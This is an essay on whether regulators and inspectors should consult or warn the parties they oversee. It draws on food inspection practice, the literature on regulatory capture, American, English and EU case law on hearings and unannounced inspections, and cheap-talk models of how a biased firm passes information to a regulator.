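# Should Oversight Bodies Consult the Parties They Constrain?

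## What consulting an overseen party can mean

An oversight body is an organisation, or sometimes a single official, that constrains or checks what others do. Regulators, inspectors and auditors are familiar examples, and outside evaluators who test AI companies' models are a recent one. The overseen party is the organisation or person whose conduct is checked. Consultation means asking the overseen party for its views or information before a decision, which the oversight body still makes.

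Oversight bodies have two main reasons to consult. The overseen party usually knows things that outsiders do not, such as how its machinery behaves or what a proposed rule would cost. People also accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the body reached it fairly, which is called procedural legitimacy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on regulation, links this legitimacy to people feeling that officials considered their views, told them what became of their comments and treated them with respect. If officials consult only for show after making up their minds, people may become less willing to accept the decision.

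One danger of consultation is a tip-off, which can give a party time to hide what a coming check would have found. Another is regulatory capture, in which officials who listen to one industry for years come to see matters its way. How serious either danger is depends a good deal on how much say the overseen party gets, and at what stage.

### From bare notice to consent

*Background Document on Public Consultation*, a paper by Rodrigo and Andrés Amo written at the OECD, distinguishes notification, where information flows one way, from consultation, where it flows both ways, and participation, where interest groups help to set objectives or draft the text. A slightly finer ranking has five levels. The lowest is bare notice, where the body announces what it will do and the overseen party can only adjust. The next is comment, usually in writing. A hearing adds the chance to argue in person.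 In joint drafting, officials and the overseen party's people write the text together. The highest level is consent, where nothing happens until the overseen party agrees.

Inviting comments and holding hearings are consultation in the ordinary sense. Notice alone is less than consultation because nobody asks the party anything, and a consent requirement is more because it gives the party a veto. Joint drafting is harder to classify, since officials formally keep the final say but may find it hard to reject a text they helped negotiate. The Netherlands long had a similar arrangement, a large network of advisory bodies, some of which seated employers and unions beside independent experts. Critics complained, as Rodrigo and Andrés Amo recount, that these bodies locked in a consensus early and left parliament little to decide. The Dutch government cut their number from 491 in 1976 to 108 in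 1993, and in 1997 replaced the rest with one advisory body for each ministry.

The best-known form of comment is the American notice-and-comment procedure, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send in data or arguments, and the agency must answer the substantive points when it publishes the final rule. It may reject a comment, but a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignores a major one.

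A party can have more or less influence than its place in this ranking suggests. Much consultation is informal, by telephone or in private meetings, and officials choose whom to contact. A firm that officials call before drafting starts may well achieve more than one that speaks for ten minutes at a public hearing. British and French regulators have traditionally treated such informal contact as normal, while Americans tend to regard it as a breach of equal access.

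### One kitchen, five points of contact

An overseen party can have a say when the oversight body writes the rule, designs the test, schedules the inspection, settles the findings or chooses the remedy. England's system for inspecting restaurant kitchens treats these five points very differently from one another. Local councils inspect the kitchens under the *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025) from the Food Standards Agency, the national food regulator.

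The agency does consult on the rules. It published the current Code in October 2025 after extensive engagement with local councils and "other key stakeholders", according to its announcement, *FSA publishes updated Food Law Codes of Practice and Practice Guidance*. It makes sense to list councils first, because the Code binds them directly and affects restaurants indirectly. Councils should in turn consult relevant stakeholders when they develop their own inspection procedures.

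The kitchen's operator has much less say over the test. The visiting officer uses professional judgement to decide which activities to examine, and the operator learns the purpose of the visit on the day. The owner has no influence over what the officer samples, but does get a safeguard against a bad measurement. An officer who takes a food sample for chemical analysis normally divides it into three parts, one for the owner, one for the laboratory and one to keep, and the owner can use their part to dispute the result. An operator who is present may watch the division and choose which part the officer keeps.

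The council decides almost entirely on its own when officers visit. Officers must come without notice unless notice is necessary and they can justify it. Surprise visits are harder to arrange in some settings. Before boarding a ship or an aircraft, officers need security clearance and should first collect information from the operator or its agent.

After the inspection, officers should discuss any breach with the operator, and the council must promptly confirm it in writing. Restaurants also receive a published hygiene rating. Under the agency's guidance, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme safeguards for businesses*, the operator can appeal, reply, and request a new inspection after making improvements. In Wales, the statutory provisions headed *Safeguards for food businesses* require the food authority to let the operator comment on the rating, and the agency may publish the comment next to it.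 Other oversight bodies involve the overseen party before publication. Under draft review, the party reads the findings and replies to them. A redaction right lets it remove defined kinds of information, such as trade secrets, from the report.

The officer and operator also discuss what needs correcting and by when, though the officer decides whether to take enforcement action. The Code asks officers to clearly distinguish legal requirements from recommendations of good practice, which is sensible because an operator may decline a recommendation but not a requirement.

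English councils consult the kitchens they inspect on findings and remedies, but hardly at all on the test or its date. A general argument for or against consultation would leave out most of what matters in this arrangement.

### What a warning gives away

Advance notice means telling the overseen party that a check will happen, when it will happen, or what the inspector will examine. Each piece of information allows a different response.

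Every restaurant owner knows that inspectors will come at some point, which is mostly useful to the public because it gives the owner a reason to keep the kitchen clean all year. But an owner who knows the date can scrub everything the night before and go back to old habits the day after. An owner who knows what the inspector will check can neglect everything else. If the inspector will look only at refrigerator temperatures, the owner may keep the refrigerators in excellent order all year while there are mice in the storeroom.

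An unannounced inspection is predictable if the overseen party can guess its date from its regular timing. The Food Standards Agency's leaflet *Food law inspections and your business* explains that inspectors visit some premises at least every six months, usually without notice. An owner who had a visit in January might start tidying up in June. A predictable inspection may therefore work more like an announced one than its designers intended.

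Advance notice becomes a tip-off when it lets the overseen party hide, or briefly correct, what the check was meant to find. Much notice does neither, and simply ensures that the manager is present and the records are available. Notice of a new rule is plainly good, since the purpose of a rule is to get people to adjust. Rodrigo and Andrés Amo list timely announcement among the reasons consultation should improve compliance, because it gives people time to do so. But an inspection fails if the overseen party adjusts only for the day of the visit.

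Under the food Code, if a laboratory result points to an offence by a manufacturer, the council should inform the manufacturer as soon as possible, but it can withhold the laboratory's certificate if releasing it might compromise the investigation.

### Capture, and what would prove it

Regulatory capture is the steady shift of oversight from serving the public interest to serving the overseen party. The worry is older than the term. Novak (2014) argues in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* that earlier generations of American reformers understood that private interests could corrupt public institutions. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it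 would incline to "take the business and railroad view of things".

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein developed a similar idea into a theory that regulatory commissions have a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In his account, they begin with energy and public backing, but the coalition that fought for them drifts away, and they eventually come to see the industry's interests as their own. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, finds the metaphor misleading because ageing happens from within, whereas capture implies a conflict that the regulated firms have won. Both views are relevant to consultation. If Bernstein is right, an agency may drift simply because industry is the only party that still comes to meetings.

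The economist Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), made the stronger claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Industries want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices, and the state can supply all of them. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In Stigler's data from the early 1930s, truck weight limits were looser in American states where farms had many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition.

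That pattern fits capture by farmers and railways, but it also fits other explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese suggest in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that long rail hauls may simply be a mark of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have written the same limits. They also point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, although nearly everyone cites the article on that subject.

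Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, respond to this looseness with a stricter test. On their definition, capture requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's own intent and action bring this about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore supply three things:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that evidence could refute it
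- a demonstrated shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A rule does not meet this test just because it pleases industry. The benefit could be a coincidence, a mistake by officials or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Suppose that restaurants object to a proposed hourly temperature log and the regulator drops it. The restaurants would be delighted whether the regulator gave way to pressure or learned that the log was useless. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the log would have done for diners. Even Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades as proof of early capture, shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

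Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases, and they accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common. Because the test requires intent, it seems especially likely to miss cases involving consultation. Most consultation consists of firms telling officials what they believe, often sincerely. If those submissions are so numerous or one-sided that the regulator loses sight of everything else, the result is information capture, even if nobody intended to harm the public. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, who write about environmental regulation, prefer a wide definition that treats capture as a risk throughout a regulatory system.

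Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off abolishing or wholly replacing the regime. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If so, finding some industry influence is more often a reason to repair a consultation procedure than to end it.

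### The case for closeness

In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) objects to the word "capture" because it ends discussion. Officials who are close to an industry get information that it would not give to an enemy, can win voluntary compliance, and hear about unintended consequences in time to avoid them. Other scholars recommend the same closeness but call it collaboration. Reiss thinks capture and collaboration differ only in degree, or in how the results look afterwards.

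Reiss draws examples on both sides from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Since 1975 the agency has run programmes in which airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of sanctions, and by one scholar's count these have produced around 900,000 reports. Yet some of the agency's staff were so close to Southwest Airlines that they let it fly problematic aircraft and warned it of upcoming inspections. In 2007 a large number of Southwest's planes turned out to violate a safety directive, and some of them had fatigue cracks. A rule in the reporting programmes guards against part of this danger by generally denying airlines a waiver for problems they disclose during an inspection or in anticipation of one.

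Reiss does not credit the reporting programmes with the long fall in fatal accidents, because too many other things changed. The article contains no new data, and Reiss offers it as a research agenda. Its argument still slightly strengthens the case for consultation, because keeping regulated parties at a distance also has drawbacks. Ingham (2022), in *Avoiding regulatory capture and regulatory discord*, uses "regulatory discord" to mean relations so hostile or remote that the regulator becomes ineffective, and suggests that regulators ask themselves whether firms ever admit a breach or whether inspectors always have to find it.

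### What different kinds of evidence can show

In *The Regulatory Process*, an article from the early 1960s, Bernstein observed that almost all regulatory programmes had come to rely on negotiation, discussion and consent, and that researchers had barely studied these practices. Much more evidence exists now, but different kinds bear on different questions.

Statutes and court rulings establish when a body must hear the overseen party and when it must keep silent, but a legal duty may be fair without being effective. Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about what the parties know and want. They are good for exposing bad arguments, but their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Experiments that randomize which inspections are announced can isolate the effect of the announcement, at least for similar inspections in similar places. Records from ordinary inspections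 cover far more cases with real money at stake, but inspectors do not choose their targets or dates at random, so a difference between two groups may have another cause.

Surveys can measure whether people felt heard, but they are weaker evidence of whether those people then obeyed, particularly when respondents report on their own conduct. Case histories show how a warning leaked or an agency changed its mind, which statistics seldom do, but investigators tend to write them after something has gone wrong. The Southwest affair shows that inspectors sometimes tip off an airline, but not how often they do.

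## Where the law requires a hearing and where it forbids a warning

Legislatures and courts have dealt with this question for centuries, mostly one case at a time. Statutes and judgments show when officials must listen to a party before acting against it, and when warning it is a crime.

Two old maxims underlie much of this law: *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side") and *nemo iudex in causa sua* ("no one may judge their own cause"). Flanagan (2007) notes in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal* that writers almost always trace the ideal of an impartial judge to these two principles, which lawyers call natural justice.

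The duty to hear the other side favours more contact with the overseen party, while the ban on judging one's own cause favours less. A court can easily satisfy both, since the defendant speaks and somebody else decides. Regulators find it harder, because an agency that needs a firm's knowledge may hear from it so often, and rely on it so heavily, that the firm comes close to judging itself.

### Judging one's own cause

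Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, argues that the ban on judging one's own case is not absolute. An absolute ban would rule out consent requirements and cast doubt on joint drafting. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, about a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised without its licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's censors were "judges, ministers, and parties". Yet in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor, have charges brought and then rule on them, a combination close to what Coke had condemned. The Court reasoned that a ban on combining these roles would invalidate too many procedures that a complex government needs.

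Vermeule concludes that impartiality has to be weighed against cost, expertise, the independence of institutions and the energy of officials. Of these, expertise matters most for consultation. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, so the best-informed decision-makers tend to be biased. Medieval English courts used local jurors who might already know the facts, whereas modern courts exclude jurors who do.

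Vermeule suggests asking what a further precaution would add to those already in place, and whether another safeguard would serve the same purpose with fewer drawbacks. The US Constitution, for example, lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, so a bare majority cannot remove its opponents.

In *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process* (1986), Redish and Marshall, by contrast, treat an independent decision-maker as the one safeguard that a fair procedure cannot do without, because a chance to speak is worth little before someone who has already taken sides. Most of Vermeule's examples concern legislators, judges and agencies, which voters, courts or rival institutions can check. A company that ruled on its own compliance would face fewer such checks, so Vermeule's argument is a stronger case for consultation than for self-regulation.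 Consultation is also a substitute safeguard of the kind Vermeule recommends, because it gives officials the party's knowledge without giving the party a vote.

### Duties to hear

American law treats general rules differently from decisions about a particular person. For general rules, an agency's main duty is notice-and-comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), defends this process on the usual grounds that it informs agencies and makes their rules more legitimate, and adds that it makes agencies more accountable.

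When the government proposes to take something from one person, the Constitution's guarantee of due process applies, and the leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Social Security officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments. They had sent him a questionnaire, told him their reasons and let him reply in writing, but he wanted an oral hearing before the payments ended. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

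- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure

Roughly, due process requires more procedure when the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by what the person stands to lose, exceeds the burden on the government, though courts do not assign numbers to these factors. In Eldridge's case, the Court thought that disability decisions rest largely on doctors' reports, which an oral hearing would seldom correct. He could also have a full hearing afterwards and recover the money if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on while they waited.

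The Mathews balancing test can also weigh against a hearing that would warn the party. If advance notice lets someone destroy evidence, the hearing raises the risk of error.

English law has no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice, but once officials do consult, they must do it properly. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the High Court accepted four conditions that lawyers now call the Gunning principles, after one of the parties:

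- officials consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage
- they give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently
- they allow adequate time for a response
- they conscientiously take the responses into account

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these conditions in 2014 in *Moseley v Haringey*. Haringey council had consulted residents on reducing help with council tax, but implied in its papers that it had no real alternative. The Court held the consultation unlawful.

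The Gunning principles prevent consultation for show, but they do little to prevent capture. They require consultation at a formative stage, when a well-organised firm can influence the outcome most. The usual remedy is to consult everyone else at the same stage.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The right applies to a fine on a named company, but not to a regulation that binds a whole industry. For legislation, the EU treaties separately require the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consult the parties concerned. The individual right is stricter, presumably because someone singled out by officials cannot rely on others in the same position to speak for them.

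### Bans on warning

The U.S. Code makes it a crime for "any person", including an inspector or a clerk, to give advance notice of a workplace safety inspection without authority. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which carries out these inspections, lists the punishment in *Penalties* (2019) as a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. If the aviation officials who warned Southwest Airlines of coming inspections had given such warnings about OSHA inspections, they would have risked prosecution.

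The words "without authority" matter because OSHA's regulations let officials announce a visit in some circumstances. They may do so if workers face an apparent imminent danger that the employer should remove at once, or if the inspection needs special preparation or has to take place after business hours. They may also give notice to make sure the right people are present, or if a senior official decides it would make the inspection more thorough. Except in cases of imminent danger, they normally may not give more than 24 hours' notice. The regulation thus allows notice that helps the inspector see more or protects workers sooner than the inspector could.

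Mining law is stricter. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 forbids advance notice of inspections that check for violations or imminent dangers, with the same maximum penalties. It also requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a quarry company's president had demanded a warrant and stopped an inspector from checking whether the firm had corrected 25 earlier violations. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the inspector, holding that laws authorising warrantless inspections of commercial property do not necessarily violate the Constitution. The Court cited mining's notorious safety record, the fact that the Act told operators what to expect, and the requirement that inspectors who were refused entry go to court rather than force their way in.

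EU competition law uses both surprise and a hearing in the same case. Under Regulation 1/2003, Commission officials who suspect a cartel may arrive at a company's offices unannounced, with a decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection. They can copy records, question staff about documents and seal rooms overnight. When someone broke a seal at the German energy company E.ON, the Commission fined the company €38 million.

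The company gets its hearing after the raid. If the Commission decides to pursue the case, it sends the company a statement of objections, which formally sets out the alleged breach and the evidence. The company may inspect the Commission's file, subject to limits such as other firms' business secrets, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer.

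This order makes sense because a company warned of a raid could shred documents, and it has little to say beforehand that could not wait. Once officials have copies, telling the company about the case no longer puts the evidence at risk, and its explanations become useful. For example, an email that looks like price-fixing may turn out to concern a lawful joint venture.

Officials who arrive unannounced may also be tempted to search beyond the inspection's stated subject. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspections of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. Before an earlier raid, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the inspection decision did not mention, and they had come across documents about it. The company was entitled to know the subject of the inspection when the inspectors arrived, even though it had no right to know the date in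 advance.

### Barlow's and the warrant obtained in secret

American courts had to decide whether a business owner's right to refuse entry would eliminate the surprise of an inspection. On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. No one had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a search warrant. The inspector did not, and Barlow refused to let him into the area where employees worked. The government went to court three months later and obtained an order on 30 December. When it presented the order on 5 January 1976, Barlow refused again.

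By then Barlow had had almost four months to correct or hide any violations. The government argued in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that requiring warrants creates this problem, because although owners cannot quickly hide structural defects, they can correct or disguise many smaller violations while an inspector is getting a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA needed a warrant, or something equivalent, to inspect a business over its owner's objection. The Court expected most owners to consent. For those who did not, it pointed to the *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues after hearing only the government's side. The inspector could then return without further notice. OSHA did not need evidence of a violation to get a warrant. It could instead show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how employees were spread across industries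 and how often inspections should occur.

The warrant protects the owner in two ways without revealing the inspection date in advance. A neutral official checks that the inspector is not singling out the firm, and the owner can read the scope of the search in the warrant when the inspector arrives. Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a warrant without real grounds for suspicion was hardly a warrant, and would have judged routine inspections only by whether they were reasonable.

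The Court was perhaps too confident about surprise when it said it was not immediately apparent why a secret warrant would lose that advantage. An owner who has just turned an inspector away knows that another visit is likely and can start fixing problems right away. The *ex parte* procedure hides the date of the return visit and shortens the wait, but it preserves surprise completely only if the inspector gets the warrant before the first visit. In its 1972 manual, OSHA told inspectors to do this when they expected a refusal, but it had dropped the instruction by November 1977.

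Companies soon contested the procedure itself. OSHA's regulation mentioned only "compulsory process", and the agency amended it in December 1978 to cover *ex parte* warrants, which are obtained without notifying the employer. In *Marshall v. Huffhines Steel Co* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the company argued that OSHA had no authority to obtain such a warrant. In another case, a federal appeals court held that the amendment was invalid because OSHA had skipped notice-and-comment. OSHA (1980) then put a new version through the full procedure, and the resulting rule made *ex parte* warrants the agency's preferred method. OSHA thus had to consult employers about its power to arrive without warning them. This was reasonable, because employers who knew about the power still did not know when OSHA would use it.

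### Rules that an announcement would defeat

Giving notice of a new rule is usually harmless, but sometimes people can profit by acting before it takes effect. If a government announces that it will freeze prices next month, sellers will raise them this month. American agencies may therefore skip notice-and-comment when they find "good cause" to think it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Seidenfeld (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* that lawyers have traditionally limited "impracticable" to unforeseen emergencies and "contrary to the public interest" to rules that advance notice would undermine.

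In late 1973 the Cost of Living Council, which then controlled American prices, raised the ceiling price of oil from existing wells. According to *Nader v. Sawhill*, the council's director, John Dunlop, said it had to act promptly and without advance notice. Producers needed an incentive to supply more oil at once, and a producer who knew the price was about to rise would have had reason to hold oil back until it did. The court accepted that the council had good cause to act without notice.

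The exception has since grown well beyond such cases. Agencies rely on it frequently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Schneider (2021), in *Judicial Review of Good Cause Determinations Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, finds that agencies now use an exception meant for rare emergencies in a significant percentage of rulemakings. Schneider also finds that courts disagree about what counts as good cause and how far to defer to the agency.

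An agency that skips the comment period can still hear from an interested party. *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) concerned a limit of 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour for truck engines. One manufacturer, Navistar, had not met the limit and told the Environmental Protection Agency that it would soon run out of the credits that kept its engines legal. Without taking comments first, the agency issued an interim rule that let manufacturers pay a penalty to sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams. Navistar's competitors, which had spent money on complying, sued and won. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no emergency beyond the difficulties that resulted from Navistar's own choices.

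Announcing this rule in advance would not have defeated its purpose. The agency had learned of the problem from the firm that wanted relief, and the firms with the best reason to object had no formal say before the rule took effect. Anyone worried about capture has good reason to read the exception narrowly, because officials who skip public comment can still talk to one company privately, and its rivals are less likely to find out in time.

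Agencies often publish an interim rule with immediate effect and invite comments afterwards. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may then treat the failure to invite comments earlier as harmless error. A late hearing is better than none, but by then the agency has committed itself, so it would be hard to meet the Gunning requirement that consultation take place while proposals are still at a formative stage.

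European judges have also accepted a hearing after the fact where surprise was essential. In 2008 the Court of Justice reviewed an EU measure that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a United Nations list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The Court agreed that officials could not warn him first, because he might have moved the money. But it held that they had to give him their reasons afterwards and let him respond. They had not done so, and the Court annulled the measure as it applied to him.

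Britain has written a similar exception into general guidance, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulators' Code* (2014), which was still current in July 2026. Nearly all British regulators must "have regard to" the Code when they set their policies and procedures, which is weaker than a duty to obey it. The Code tells regulators who find a breach to explain their reasons and offer the business a chance for dialogue. They need not do so if they can show that a serious breach calls for immediate enforcement, or that dialogue would be likely to defeat the purpose of the enforcement action. One example would be a food company that might move contaminated stock overnight.

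### Three reasons for a hearing

Lawyers usually defend hearings on grounds of accuracy, respect and acceptance, and the three do not always support the same procedure.

Accuracy explains most of the law above. It justifies the hearing, which can correct officials' mistakes, and also the surprise inspection, which shows the workplace as it normally is. The law can therefore consistently deny a company notice of an inspection and still give it a full reply to the findings, including, in some systems, a review of the draft report. But accuracy justifies hearing a party only if the party has something useful to add, and the Court more or less concluded that an oral hearing for Eldridge would not. The argument is also weaker when officials cannot check what a party with a strong interest tells them.

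The argument from respect is that people deserve a chance to speak before officials decide their case, even if nothing they say changes the result. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners who wanted an oral hearing, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court wrote that a fair hearing tends to improve decisions, but also that justice requires due respect for the people whose rights are at stake. A prisoner who never gets to speak may reasonably feel that the board has not treated him as a person.

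It is much less clear that anyone can insult a corporation in this way. A company has no feelings or dignity of its own, although its owners and staff do. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Barlow's* but did not fully resolve it. The Court said that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, protects the privacy and security of individuals, and then applied it to commercial buildings. That is easier to accept for a plumbing business with Bill Barlow at the counter than for a multinational with distant shareholders.

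Other rulings do distinguish companies from people. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), American corporations have been able to object to unreasonable searches but not to claim the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that an individual under investigation for insider dealing may refuse to give answers that could establish their own guilt. Companies in competition cases have narrower protection and must answer factual questions even if the answers help prove a breach.

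Respect is a real reason to consult a sole trader or a family restaurant. For a large corporation it adds little, and the case for consulting has to rest on accuracy and acceptance. If respect for a corporation means respect for the people who depend on it, it is a reason to hear those people, whose interests may differ from the management's. Workers whom a factory closure could ruin surely deserve a hearing, and so do the people whom the factory's fumes make ill.

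The argument from acceptance rests on procedural legitimacy, and regulators seem to believe it. *The Enforcement Guide* (2025), which explains how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority investigates firms, says that effective regulation depends significantly on an open and cooperative relationship with them. Whether fair treatment makes organisations comply is an empirical question. The argument also leaves open whose acceptance counts. Private meetings may reconcile a company to a rule but make everyone else suspicious of it, whereas public comment at least lets outsiders see what the company asked for.

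### An untested division of labour

Different legal systems have arrived at much the same arrangement, which is mild evidence in its favour. But they have also borrowed from one another, and a procedure can last for centuries because lawyers are used to it. Courts mostly see cases in which someone objected, so judges rarely hear about an inspection that found nothing because a clerk phoned a warning the day before, or about a consultation that improved a rule.

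A legal duty to "have regard to" dialogue evidently does not guarantee much dialogue. Before the British government issued the current Regulators' Code, it reviewed an earlier one. Local Government Lawyer reported in *Government produces "clearer" Regulators Code in bid to change culture* that the review found regulators had applied the old code inconsistently and that it had not changed their culture. The government responded with a shorter code that was easier to follow, which it hoped would encourage trust and open dialogue.

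The Court in *Barlow's* conceded in a footnote that its ruling might lead more owners to turn inspectors away. It did not know how seriously that would hamper enforcement, and wrote that "we can only await the development of evidence".

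## Mathematical models of asking the overseen party and of warning it

Mathematical models help identify what evidence to look for, but they cannot supply the evidence that the Court in *Barlow's* was waiting for. Models of advice cover how much a regulator can learn by asking a firm that prefers a different decision from the one the regulator would prefer. Inspection models cover what a firm does if it knows or can guess when the inspector is coming.

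### What an interested firm can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice. One party knows a fact, the other makes a decision, and they want somewhat different decisions. The informed party can say anything without effort or penalty, and nobody can check it, so economists call such messages "cheap talk".

Suppose a regulator is setting an emission limit for a factory. The right limit lies between 0 (strict) and 1 (loose), depending on how hard the emissions are to control. Only the firm knows how hard that is, and to the regulator every value of the right limit is equally likely. The regulator wants the right limit, while the firm wants one 0.1 looser, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit chosen and its own ideal, so large misses count much more than small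 ones.

A regulator who asks nothing does best to set the limit at 0.5, and the expected squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Complete honesty is not a stable alternative. If the regulator believed every report, a firm whose right limit was 0.4 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the firm would add 0.2, and the reports would soon mean nothing. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention but, instead of admitting it, tells the president that the conflict is really serious.

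The firm can, however, credibly give a vague answer. Suppose that it says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the right limit is below or above some dividing point *t*. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". The arrangement is stable only if a firm exactly at the dividing point does not care which word it uses. That firm wants a limit of *t* + 0.1, so this has to lie halfway between the two limits on offer:

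*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

The solution is *t* = 0.3. The regulator sets a limit of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A firm whose right limit is 0.2 wants 0.3, so it truthfully says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but its only possible lie is to say "high", which would give it a limit far above the one it wants.

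Within a range of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12, and the right limit falls in that range with probability *w*. The expected squared error is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure as 37/1200. A single vague answer from a biased firm thus reduces the regulator's expected squared error by 63%.

The firm also gains. Its expected loss always equals the regulator's plus the square of the bias, so the firm's loss falls from about 0.093 to 0.041. Before it learns its own costs, the firm would be happy to promise complete honesty, but it cannot be trusted to keep that promise once it knows them.

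Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the general condition for this example, which is that each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1 the ranges grow by 0.4, so there is room for two, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7, but not for a third. A smaller bias leaves room for more:

| Firm's bias | Credible messages | Dividing points | Expected squared error |
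|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing learned) | none | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | six | 0.003 |

With two messages, the dividing point is ½ minus twice the bias, which reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At or above that bias, the firm would say "high" whatever the truth, so the regulator would learn nothing by asking.

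These are the best results the two sides can reach. There is always another stable outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the regulator ignores the firm and the firm therefore has no reason to say anything informative. The hostile relations that Ingham calls regulatory discord look similar. So in the model, consultation can be informative when interests are close, but it is not guaranteed to be.

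The cut-off at 0.25 also depends on the messages arriving clearly. Blume and colleagues show that a little noise can help. With a bias of 0.1 and one message in 126 going astray, the firm can credibly use three messages, and the expected error falls slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200. The regulator suspects that a "low" message may be a mistake and so responds with a slightly looser limit, which makes the firm more willing to send it. Noise also lets some information through at biases between 0.25 and 0.5. Since it would be odd to garble a consultation on purpose, the result is mainly a warning against treating 0.25 as a fixed threshold.

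### Promises, proof and better questions

The regulator in this model listens to the firm and then sets whatever limit seems best. Wolitzky points out that more outcomes become possible if the decision-maker can commit in advance to a rule for responding. In the emissions example, if the regulator let the firm choose, every limit would be 0.1 too loose. The squared error would be 0.01, about a third of the error when the regulator consults the firm and then decides. A promise to grant any request up to 0.9 would reduce the error slightly more, to about 0.009.

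In this example, self-regulation is therefore more accurate than consultation, even though it moves every decision in the industry's favour. This should not persuade many regulators, because it requires a bias that is small, known and stable. If the bias turned out to be 0.4, letting the firm choose would give a squared error of 0.16, about twice as bad as asking nothing. The calculation also treats a limit that is too loose as no worse than one that is too strict, which is hard to accept if loose limits make people ill. But it does show that a consistent bias towards industry and a large average error are different problems, and that removing the first can make the second worse.

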